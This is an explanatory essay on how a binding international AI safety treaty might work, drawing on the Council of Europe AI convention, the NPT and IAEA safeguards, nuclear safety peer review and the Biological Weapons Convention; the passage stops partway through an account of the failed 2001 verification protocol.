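# An international AI safety treaty: what nuclear and biosecurity regimes offer as models

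## What would a mandatory AI safety treaty be, and does one exist?

A mandatory AI safety treaty would be an agreement under international law that requires states to control the most dangerous kinds of artificial intelligence and makes them accountable to one another for doing so. No such treaty exists as of December 2026. The version discussed here would require states to report serious AI incidents to each other, enforce red lines, and control the release of powerful models. A serious incident is an event involving an AI system that is grave enough that states must report it. A red line is a use, behaviour or capability of AI that states agree must not occur.

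A government could legislate on all of this alone, but its laws would fall short in each case. It can order its own companies to report incidents, but it has no right to hear about an accident abroad whose effects may cross its border. If it bans a dangerous capability by itself, developers in rival states may gain, which gives every government a reason to regulate its own industry lightly. Blocking a model's release at home does not stop a developer elsewhere from putting a similar model online. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of proposals made since 2023, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found much the same reasoning among researchers. They add that checking compliance will probably take cooperation between states because the supply chain for AI hardware is global.

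A few technical terms recur in these proposals. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the trained numbers that determine how it behaves, can be downloaded by anyone, so its developer cannot undo the release. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). More training compute tends to mean more capability, so regulators use it as a first filter. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act, for example, has one at 10²⁵ FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros).

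### How a treaty comes to bind

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980), concluded in 1969 and in force eleven years later, sets out the basic rules. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* notes that a document's name is a poor guide to whether it is a treaty, although governments often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they are not creating binding obligations. The Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, is a political text of that sort.

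Governments first negotiate a treaty's text and adopt it, either by the consent of all who took part or, at an international conference, normally by a two-thirds vote. They then sign it. If the treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind a state to its terms. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, signing expresses a willingness to continue the treaty-making process and immediately obliges the state not to act in ways that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. That obligation ends once the state makes clear that it will not join.

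A signatory ratifies a treaty to consent to its obligations, often after a vote in its parliament. Most large treaties enter into force only after a minimum number of states have ratified them, and until then their main provisions bind no one. A state becomes a state party once it has consented to the treaty and the treaty is in force for it. It must then carry out the treaty in good faith, and it cannot use domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. A state that does not join has no obligations under the treaty.

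A state can also join a treaty in part by making a reservation, a statement on signing or ratifying that excludes or modifies certain provisions for itself. A reservation is allowed unless the treaty prohibits it or it conflicts with the treaty's object and purpose, and another state that doesn't object within twelve months is normally treated as having accepted it. Reservations are reciprocal, so if one state exempted itself from reporting incidents at its military laboratories, the other parties would not have to report such incidents to it. The drafters of a safety treaty would have good reason to ban reservations to the central duties, but doing so could keep out some of the states they most want to join.

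States would also have to decide how much to settle at the outset. A single detailed treaty puts the thresholds, deadlines and inspection rights into the text that states ratify. A framework convention sets general duties and institutions and leaves the detailed rules to later protocols or annexes. The United Nations guide gives the ozone layer as an example of the second method. A 1985 convention set general objectives, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol added specific obligations. A framework convention on AI would let states begin before they agree on thresholds and deadlines, but they might stop before adopting detailed rules. Scholefield and colleagues discuss the case for a framework convention made by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, who would reduce that risk by listing the intended protocols in advance, with timetables for negotiating them, and by specifying the verification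 arrangements from the start.

A less obvious difficulty is that amending a treaty requires the consent of all the parties unless the treaty provides otherwise. A compute threshold in the main text could therefore stay fixed for years while better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. One draft treaty in the review would have the parties reconsider the threshold at least once a year, and two specialists in compute regulation, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. A threshold that needs revising that often probably belongs in an annex that a technical body can update.

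### How a duty on states reaches a company

Treaties of this kind bind states, but private companies build most frontier models. Each state party therefore has to apply its treaty duties to developers through domestic law, either by passing a statute or by relying on an existing one. The statute names a national authority to apply the treaty to companies and laboratories in that state, and gives it powers to demand documents, order tests or impose fines. A developer that refuses the authority's demands breaks domestic law. If the state never passed the statute, or left the authority without staff, the developer may have broken no law, and the state is accountable to the other parties.

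The European Commission (2025) proposed that the EU meet the duty on private companies in the Council of Europe's AI convention through the AI Act and other existing law. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as European Interest reported in *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On ratifying, the EU declared that it would implement the AI Act to apply the convention's principles to companies that supply or use AI systems in its territory. A company in France or Poland therefore deals with the Act and the officials who enforce it, and may never have to read the treaty.

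Other governments have chosen differently. Norway declared that it would apply the same chapters of the convention to private actors. Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures", which the convention allows. Two companies doing the same thing could therefore face quite different rules under the same treaty.

### The one binding AI treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. It adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius that September. The EU and eleven states outside the Council, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, joined the negotiations, but China did not. Once the convention is in force, China could join only by invitation and with the agreement of every existing party.

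The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (Council of Europe, 2024) obliges each party to keep the design, use and retirement of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets out principles such as transparency, accountability and respect for human dignity. Parties must give people whose rights an AI system harms a way to complain and, where the context calls for it, must seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. They must also maintain measures to identify and reduce risks, including testing before first use "where appropriate".

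The convention was not yet in force in late October 2026, and accounts that say it took effect in November 2025 are wrong. The Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories in late October, twenty states and the EU. The most recent was Albania, whose signature the Council of Europe (2026) announced in June. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău, according to a separate notice from the Council of Europe (2026). The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member state. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, a waiting period of at least three months means the convention could not take effect before April 2027.

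The Council of Europe's AI convention would not be a safety regime even once in force. According to its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the convention is not intended to regulate AI technologies as such or to create new human rights obligations. Its closest provision to a red line requires each party to assess for itself whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban. Parties must exchange relevant information about incidents "as appropriate", but the convention specifies no triggering event or deadline. It also has no compute threshold and no rule on releasing model weights.

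The exemptions matter more for safety than for ordinary human rights cases. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, and the convention does not cover national defence at all. The explanatory report narrows the first exemption somewhat by keeping regular police work in scope, along with dual-use systems whose intended use is unrelated to national security. Critics doubt that such limits would hold. SecurityWeek quoted Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who described the obligations as "overbroad and fraught with caveats" and questioned whether anyone could enforce them.

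Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption is reasonable for a treaty about the treatment of citizens, but for frontier models it leaves out much of the period that worries safety researchers, since thieves can steal a model's weights before its release and a developer may lose control of a system during testing. Under the explanatory report, a party may meet its duty regarding private companies through voluntary measures. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) criticised this lack of clarity as a threat to legal certainty, particularly given how much AI development private companies do.

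The convention has weak provisions for checking compliance. Its final chapters (Council of Europe, 2024) require each party to report on its own measures within two years of joining and periodically after that. A Conference of the Parties discusses problems, on no fixed schedule, and can make non-binding recommendations. Each party must set up an independent oversight mechanism at home, but there are no international inspectors and no penalties. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and a party can leave on little more than three months' notice. The convention forbids all reservations except one, which lets a federal state adjust its obligations to its own division of powers. That exception could matter in the United States, where California enacted a frontier AI law in 2025.

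### What earlier proposals share and dispute

Proposals for what a stricter treaty might contain have so far come from researchers and campaign groups. Most of those that Scholefield and colleagues compared start from a compute threshold. Above it, developers would typically face tests of their models for dangerous capabilities and have to protect the weights from theft. Many researchers would add audits of how a company manages risk. Compute is also the usual basis for verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping its obligations. Chips are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain, so authorities can require reports of sales, make cloud companies check their customers, look for data centres by satellite and, if necessary, carry out inspections.

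The proposed thresholds differ by a factor of ten thousand. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil put theirs at 10²¹ FLOP, Tolga Bilge at 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues at 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI at 10²⁵. The EU's AI Act also uses 10²⁵, and a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Some proposals add further tiers. Bilge, for example, would reserve models above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibit anything above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Other researchers distrust compute as a measure of risk, because its link to capability is an observed regularity and could weaken. They would also consider the amount of training data, the number of parameters or the model's expected capabilities, but each of these is either harder to measure or predict than compute or adds little to what compute already shows.

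A second dispute is over whether governments must prove a model dangerous or developers must prove it safe. Luca Righetti, a researcher on AI risk, assumes the burden will fall on governments, and wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would put the burden on developers, as other high-risk industries do, though they concede that developers cannot yet explain how their systems reach conclusions. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Until that changes, many results will be inconclusive, and whether a doubtful model goes ahead will depend on who bears the burden of proof.

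There is no agreement on legal form either. PauseAI, Bilge, and Miotti and Wasil want a treaty with an international body to run it. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues prefer a framework convention and list nine possible protocols. Trager and colleagues describe an organisation that would certify whether states meet international standards. Certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Others think rivalry between the United States, China and the EU rules out a binding agreement for now, and would instead build on voluntary codes, technical standards and existing institutions.

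The agreement among these authors is useful evidence of what specialists consider workable, but weak evidence of what states would accept, since no government wrote any of the drafts and many of the authors already favoured binding rules. Scholefield and colleagues favour a treaty and end by proposing their own Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Its listed provisions do not include incident reporting, which they recommend separately as a step that could build public support by making harm visible.

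The review points to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for the institution that would run such a treaty. A United Nations conference approved the agency's statute in 1956, and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 widened its mandate.

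## How do the nuclear regimes work, and how well have they worked?

Two international regimes govern nuclear technology, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a role in both. The non-proliferation regime aims to keep nuclear material out of weapons through a treaty, inspections and trade controls. The nuclear safety regime aims to prevent accidents and largely relies on states to report on themselves. Governments have accepted far stricter duties on weapons than on safety, but people who want a "nuclear model" for AI often treat the two regimes as one.

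### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It has eleven articles, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, keeps the text online. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because they exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

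Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. Under Article II, the rest promise not to make or receive them, or to seek help in making them. Article III obliges the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, but places no such obligation on the five nuclear-weapon states. Under safeguards, the agency uses accounting and inspections to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

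In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and know-how. Article V promised cheap access to peaceful nuclear explosions, a 1960s idea that came to nothing. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is more exact about safeguards than about disarmament. The first non-nuclear-weapon states to join had 180 days to start negotiating their safeguards agreements and another eighteen months to bring them into force. Article VI, the disarmament clause, sets no deadline, and nobody inspects for compliance. Many non-nuclear-weapon states see it as an obligation that the five recognized nuclear-weapon states have never met, and the parties argue about this whenever they review the treaty.

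The treaty's later articles cover withdrawal, amendment and duration. A party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal under this provision in 2003. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of all the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA's board. The parties have never passed one. In 1995, when the treaty's original 25-year term ran out, they agreed to extend it indefinitely.

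### How safeguards work

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the kind that Article III requires, the state first declares to the agency what nuclear material it has and where, and hands over the design of each facility that handles it. Inspectors visit to check that the facilities match their designs.

The operator then keeps accounts of the material, rather as a bank does of money. It records what comes in and goes out, takes stock at intervals, and works out how much it cannot account for:

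material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

In a store of intact fuel rods, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material should be zero. It is almost never zero in a plant that dissolves fuel or processes powder, because measurements have errors and some material sticks in the pipes. If such a plant separated 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements were off by 1%, its records could be wrong by 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs, even if the operator were honest.

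Inspectors cannot recount everything on each visit, so they fix seals to containers and install cameras in storage areas. An unbroken seal is evidence that nobody has opened a container since the last count. If a seal breaks or a camera stops recording, the agency loses what it calls continuity of knowledge and may have to measure the material again.

During an inspection, the agency's staff compare the operator's records with the state's reports, count items, take radiation readings and send samples to a laboratory. The agency evaluates the results and draws a conclusion about each state once a year. If it finds a problem that the state does not resolve, its 35-nation Board of Governors can declare the state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council. Inspectors have no power to seize material or close a plant.

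The intensity of inspections depends on a number called the significant quantity. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives the agency's definition as roughly the amount of material from which the manufacture of a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out, allowing for losses in the process. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is 25 kg of that isotope. Below 20% enrichment, the figure rises to 75 kg because the material would need further enrichment for use in a bomb.

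The agency's goal is to detect the loss of one significant quantity in time to react. This means within one month for highly enriched uranium, as the agency reminded Iran in a letter (IAEA, 2025), and within about a year for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore need to visit a store of bomb-usable material far more often than a store of ordinary reactor fuel.

The significant quantity also determines how much inspectors must measure. Suppose a store has 200 containers, each holding 2 kg of plutonium. A thief would have to empty four to get 8 kg. Inspectors choosing containers at random must measure 87 to have a 90% chance of picking at least one of the four. If the significant quantity were 4 kg, the thief would need to empty only two containers, and the inspectors would have to measure 137. Critics have long called 8 kg too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of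 plutonium, but a lower figure would require much more work from the agency.

These figures are part of the agency's technical practice, not the NPT, so the agency can revise them without asking 191 states to ratify an amendment. A compute threshold kept in a technical annex could be revised the same way.

### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969 and accepted safeguards. In the 1980s inspectors went to its main nuclear site, Tuwaitha, about twice a year, found the declared fuel in place and reported no problems. After the 1991 Gulf War the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered that Iraq had spent most of the previous decade trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings near the ones the inspectors visited.

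Iraq ran its secret programme mainly with material and equipment that it never declared, so the accounting correctly showed no loss from the declared stock. During routine visits, inspectors could go only to agreed points in declared facilities. The agency had the right to request special inspections elsewhere, but it had never done so at an undeclared site, and it had little information of its own about where to look.

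The IAEA's board approved a remedy, the model Additional Protocol, in 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, and the manufacture of parts such as centrifuge components. Inspectors can visit more places with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' for buildings on a site where they are already working. They can also wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles, which may reveal undeclared enrichment.

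An Additional Protocol is a separate agreement that a state may refuse. In 2025 the IAEA counted 144 states with one in force, out of 191 with some kind of safeguards agreement. Inspectors can usually vouch only for the material a state has declared unless it has a protocol in force, in which case they may eventually reach the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country is in peaceful use.

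The agency reached the broader conclusion for 75 states in 2025 and was still evaluating another 63 that had a protocol, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The EU also complained that some states with very little nuclear material still use an outdated, lighter form of agreement. The agency cannot draw any conclusion about these states.

IAEA safeguards are least extensive in the states that have nuclear weapons. Of the 190 states in which the agency applied safeguards in 2024, 182 had comprehensive agreements, and the other eight all have nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, have narrower agreements, and the five states that the NPT recognizes as nuclear-weapon states have voluntary ones (Nuclear Engineering International, *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*).

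### Controlling the supply

Inspections are easier if a state cannot readily buy what it would need for a secret programme. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids parties to supply non-nuclear-weapon states with nuclear material, or with equipment specially designed to produce or process it, unless the material is subject to safeguards. The article does not list the equipment, and it does not bind exporters outside the treaty.

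In 1974, India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common guidelines in 1978. Members license exports of items on an agreed list and ask the buyer for assurances about peaceful use and safeguards. In 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program, the group added a second list of dual-use goods, such as precision machine tools, and agreed to make comprehensive safeguards a general condition of nuclear supply.

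The group now has 48 member governments and is not based on a treaty. Its guidelines take effect only through each member's export laws, and it decides by consensus. This arrangement made the group quick to set up, but it also lets members bend the rules. In 2008 they exempted India from the comprehensive safeguards condition, largely at the urging of the United States. Smugglers have also evaded the group's control lists. The network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea before Western governments broke it up in 2004. It ordered some of its parts from a factory in Malaysia, which was not a member of the group.

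### The record in numbers

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There are nine today, which is remarkably few compared with what well-informed people expected in the early 1960s. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

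It is hard to say how much the NPT has limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Many states that could have built them had an American security guarantee, and Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan directly to stop their weapons programmes. Bombs are also expensive. The treaty probably helped by giving governments some confidence that their neighbours were not arming, but there is no way to know what would have happened without it. The record on disarmament is also mixed. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, mostly through agreements between Washington and Moscow.

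The system took decades to build. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, but the Soviet Union rejected it. President Eisenhower suggested an atomic energy agency in 1953, and the IAEA opened in 1957. Ireland proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, twelve years before the NPT took effect. Comprehensive safeguards followed in the early 1970s. The Additional Protocol came about 25 years after that, prompted by the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program.

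*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from this history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the failure of the Baruch Plan to Soviet suspicion that it would lock in American dominance. They argue that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to limit the number of nuclear-armed states. If they are right, the decades of delay were due less to drafting than to the time it took for the two leading powers' interests to align.

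The inspectorate is small for what it does. The agency has several hundred inspectors at most. Nuclear Engineering International reported that they spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, on more than 3,000 visits and other checks at over 1,300 locations. On an average day, about 38 inspectors were in the field worldwide. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million to verification in 2026, out of a regular budget of €442.1 million. Member states refused even an increase for inflation, although the agency safeguards more material and more facilities than ever before.

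Some of that money arrives late. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* put unpaid dues at €124.2 million, nearly a third of what members owed for 2025, and called the rise unprecedented. An opinion article, *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026), reports that the United States and China together account for 45% of the budget and have increasingly paid late. Members lose their vote only when they are more than two years behind on their dues. An AI inspectorate with the same funding rules would depend on the two countries it would have most reason to inspect.

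### The regime in 2026

The NPT's parties meet about every five years to review it. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row after 2015 and 2022 (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). The treaty still has 191 parties and its obligations remain in force. The next conference is due in 2031.

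*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) traces the final breakdown to a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. Meanwhile, the five nuclear-weapon states, which agreed on little else, had worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

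The IAEA still carries out inspections in most of the world, but it cannot verify the stock that worries it most. The Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) that the agency has been unable to verify Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium since the attacks of June 2025. The agency last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%. That would contain up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, and inspectors should normally check such material every month. Iran says it will resume full safeguards when conditions permit, but cannot discuss monitoring under the threat of further attack.

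In the quarter before the IAEA board's November meeting, inspectors worked at only one Iranian site, the undamaged power plant at Bushehr, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. The agency does not know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan, which its inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. Safeguards provided a precise figure for Iran's uranium up to the month the bombing began. Since then the agency has lacked the access it needs to update that figure, and it has no means of forcing entry.

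### Nuclear safety works differently

After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments quickly adopted a convention that requires them to notify one another of accidents. They took until 1994 to adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which entered into force two years later and covers civil nuclear power plants on land. Each party must have a safety law, a regulator with adequate powers and staff, and a licensing system. Each party must also assess the safety of its plants before they open and throughout their lives.

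Every three years the parties submit national reports on how they are meeting these duties. Other governments read the reports, send written questions, and discuss the answers at a review meeting in Vienna. The convention has no inspectors and no penalties. A sister treaty on spent fuel and radioactive waste uses the same method. The IAEA also sends expert teams to look at power plants, but only when a government invites them.

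Japan was a party to the safety convention from the start. The convention requires countries to separate their nuclear regulators effectively from the bodies that promote nuclear power, yet Japan's regulator was part of the ministry that promoted it. About fifteen years of peer review had not changed this when the Fukushima plant melted down in 2011. Japan created an independent regulator the following year. Switzerland then proposed an amendment that would have pushed countries to bring old plants closer to modern standards. Countries could not agree on it at a 2015 conference and adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

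Defenders of peer review reply that governments talk more frankly when no punishment can follow, and that many would never have joined a stricter convention. This argument has some merit. Much of the enforcement in nuclear safety comes from national regulators, which can refuse a licence or shut down a reactor. But where the regulator is weak, other countries can do little under the convention except ask awkward questions.

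The IAEA's budget reflects the difference. Its regular funding for safety and security totals €42.8 million in 2026, a quarter of what it spends on verification.

### Which regime do AI proposals copy?

Proposals for international AI institutions draw mostly on the nuclear non-proliferation regime. Hatz found that they repeatedly cite the IAEA as a model, usually for its monitoring and verification. Several also borrow the NPT's bargain. Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict supplies of essential inputs to states that stayed out.

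Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, follow the same model in more detail. They want a "Compute Pause Button" that could stop any training run above a set amount of compute. A global registry would track chips much as safeguards track uranium, and export controls would fill the role of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They also propose production quotas and limits built into the chips, which go beyond the nuclear precedent. Their stated inspirations include the NPT, the IAEA, the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement on exports of arms and dual-use goods.

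A newer group of studies in Hatz's review does draw on nuclear safety, but uses national regulators as the model. These studies propose requiring developers to show that risks stay below a fixed level, as reactor operators must. Some also propose that developers decide in advance which accidents and near misses they will report.

A treaty on AI incidents, red lines and model releases would need parts of both the non-proliferation and nuclear safety regimes. Its red lines would resemble the NPT's ban on acquiring weapons. Its incident reports and pre-release tests would be closer to nuclear safety, where governments have refused compulsory international inspection even after Chernobyl and Fukushima. An "IAEA for AI" that could inspect AI companies' safety practices without their consent would have a power that the IAEA has never had over the safety of nuclear power plants.

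The NPT's division of states into two classes is another problem for anyone who wants to copy it closely. The treaty requires inspections in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, but exempts the five recognised nuclear powers. An AI treaty on that pattern would require inspections in nearly every country except the United States and China, whose companies build most frontier models.

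The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow are the better precedent for inspections between leading powers. Mauricio Baker examines them in one of the studies that Hatz reviewed. American and Soviet inspectors began visiting each other's missile sites in 1988. Visits under the last of these treaties, New START, stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The treaty expired in February 2026.

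## What do the biological weapons ban and health treaties show?

The Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapon but has no inspectors. It opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975 and now has 189 parties, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came two decades later, sends inspectors into factories. The World Health Organization's (WHO) more recent Pandemic Agreement would reward countries for sharing dangerous pathogens.

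### A ban defined by purpose

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids parties to make, acquire or keep germs and toxins in types and amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Lawyers call this a general-purpose criterion because it restricts material according to its purpose instead of listing banned germs. A vaccine laboratory may keep a flask of anthrax bacteria to test its products, but a government that grows tonnes of the same strain is in breach, since no peaceful purpose needs that much.

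Article I of the 1972 convention covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", which includes methods that didn't exist then, such as genome editing. In August 2026 the chair of a working group on the convention raised recent reports of AI being used to design viruses unknown in nature, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The ban already applies to such viruses if someone makes them for use as weapons.

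Purpose is hard to check, however. The same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a bomb. The convention doesn't ban research as such, and it allows defensive work, which can mean making a small amount of a weapon agent to test a vaccine or a detector. Two governments could look at the same laboratory and honestly disagree about whether its work was legal.

The parties must also destroy any stocks and pass domestic laws against biological weapons, and they must not help anyone else acquire them, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The unit has four staff and is the closest thing the convention has to a secretariat. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Russia made the first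 such complaint in 2022, about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation.

### Reports in place of inspections

In 1986 the parties agreed to send each other yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures. The reports are meant to cover high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, vaccine plants and past weapons work. A record 113 states reported in 2024, about 60% of the parties. By 12 September 2025, 108 had reported that year.

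Daniel Feakes, head of the support unit, said at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025) that 35 parties had never reported, down from 62 in 2020. He said the unit had run 55 training events on the forms since 2022, and that nine states had reported for the first time in 2025. Officials had told the unit that they lacked staff or the legal power to demand information from other ministries. Some failures to report were therefore probably due to weak administration rather than concealment.

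Few governments seem to study the reports they receive. In a survey of about 60 people at a 2024 workshop for the officials responsible for the convention in each country, 59% said they never or hardly ever looked at other countries' reports, and 7% said they looked regularly. The sample was small, but these were the people with most reason to look. About 65% of the 2025 reports were closed to the public, so outside researchers could not read those. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, also raise concerns about whether the reports are complete and accurate. The unit describes the reports as "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification".

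### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped write the convention and was one of the three governments that held its official copies. It was also building the largest biological weapons programme in history at about the time the convention took effect. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that the Soviet government created in the early 1970s and presented as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. By the 1980s the programme employed tens of thousands of people and could produce anthrax by the tonne.

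In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised the outbreak under the convention in 1980, but received the same explanation and had no right to send inspectors. Some respected American scientists found the explanation plausible. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

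Western governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited four sites in 1991 and saw production equipment and test chambers that made little sense for vaccines, though their hosts insisted the work was defensive. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to further visits to one another's sites. Russian teams visited sites owned by the American drug company Pfizer, and the experience made the industry warier of inspections. The visits ended in the mid-1990s, before any Western team had entered Russia's main military laboratories.

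The Soviet case shows that a major power could break the ban for nearly twenty years without anyone proving it. It is weaker evidence that inspections would have stopped the programme, since the visitors in 1991 saw suspicious equipment but could not establish what it was for. Inspections might still have helped by giving the United States an accepted way to show that it had stopped its own programme. It had none at the time, and Soviet scientists later recalled their superiors telling them that the Americans were cheating too.

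### Why the verification protocol failed

In 1991 the parties asked a group of experts, known as VEREX, whether compliance with the convention could be verified. The group found that available measures would strengthen the convention, and a later conference accepted this finding, according to the Arms Control Association. Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995. By 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a compromise text. Under it, states would declare their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and production plants. A new organisation would visit some declared sites and investigate suspected breaches.

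The United States rejected the proposed protocol on 25 July 2001. The US negotiator, Donald Mahley, had three main worries, according to Kellerhals (2001), in *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says*. He worried that inspectors at biodefence laboratories might learn which threats American vaccines and detectors could not handle, that inspectors at drug companies might learn trade secrets, and that some states hoped to use the protocol to weaken the export controls that kept sensitive equipment from them.

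The US government also doubted that the protocol would expose violators. A State Department spokesman said in International Information Programs' *U.S. Sees "Significant Risks" in Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) that the protocol added "nothing new to our verification capabilities". A government with a secret programme could leave it off the declaration, as Iraq had done with its nuclear work. On this view, inspections would burden honest states while letting dishonest ones appear compliant.

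Supporters of the protocol replied that it could be useful without catching every cheat. Declarations would give governments something to compare with their own intelligence, and a cheat would have to keep a false story consistent for years. James Leonard, a former American ambassador, told Congress that the text had clear flaws but that "our security [would be] enhanced" by completing it, as reported by International Information Programs (2001). On trade secrets, supporters could point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which already let companies cover sensitive equipment during inspections of chemical plants. European governments with large drug industries were ready to proceed. Over 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks had backed the chairman's text as the basis for a final decision, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*.

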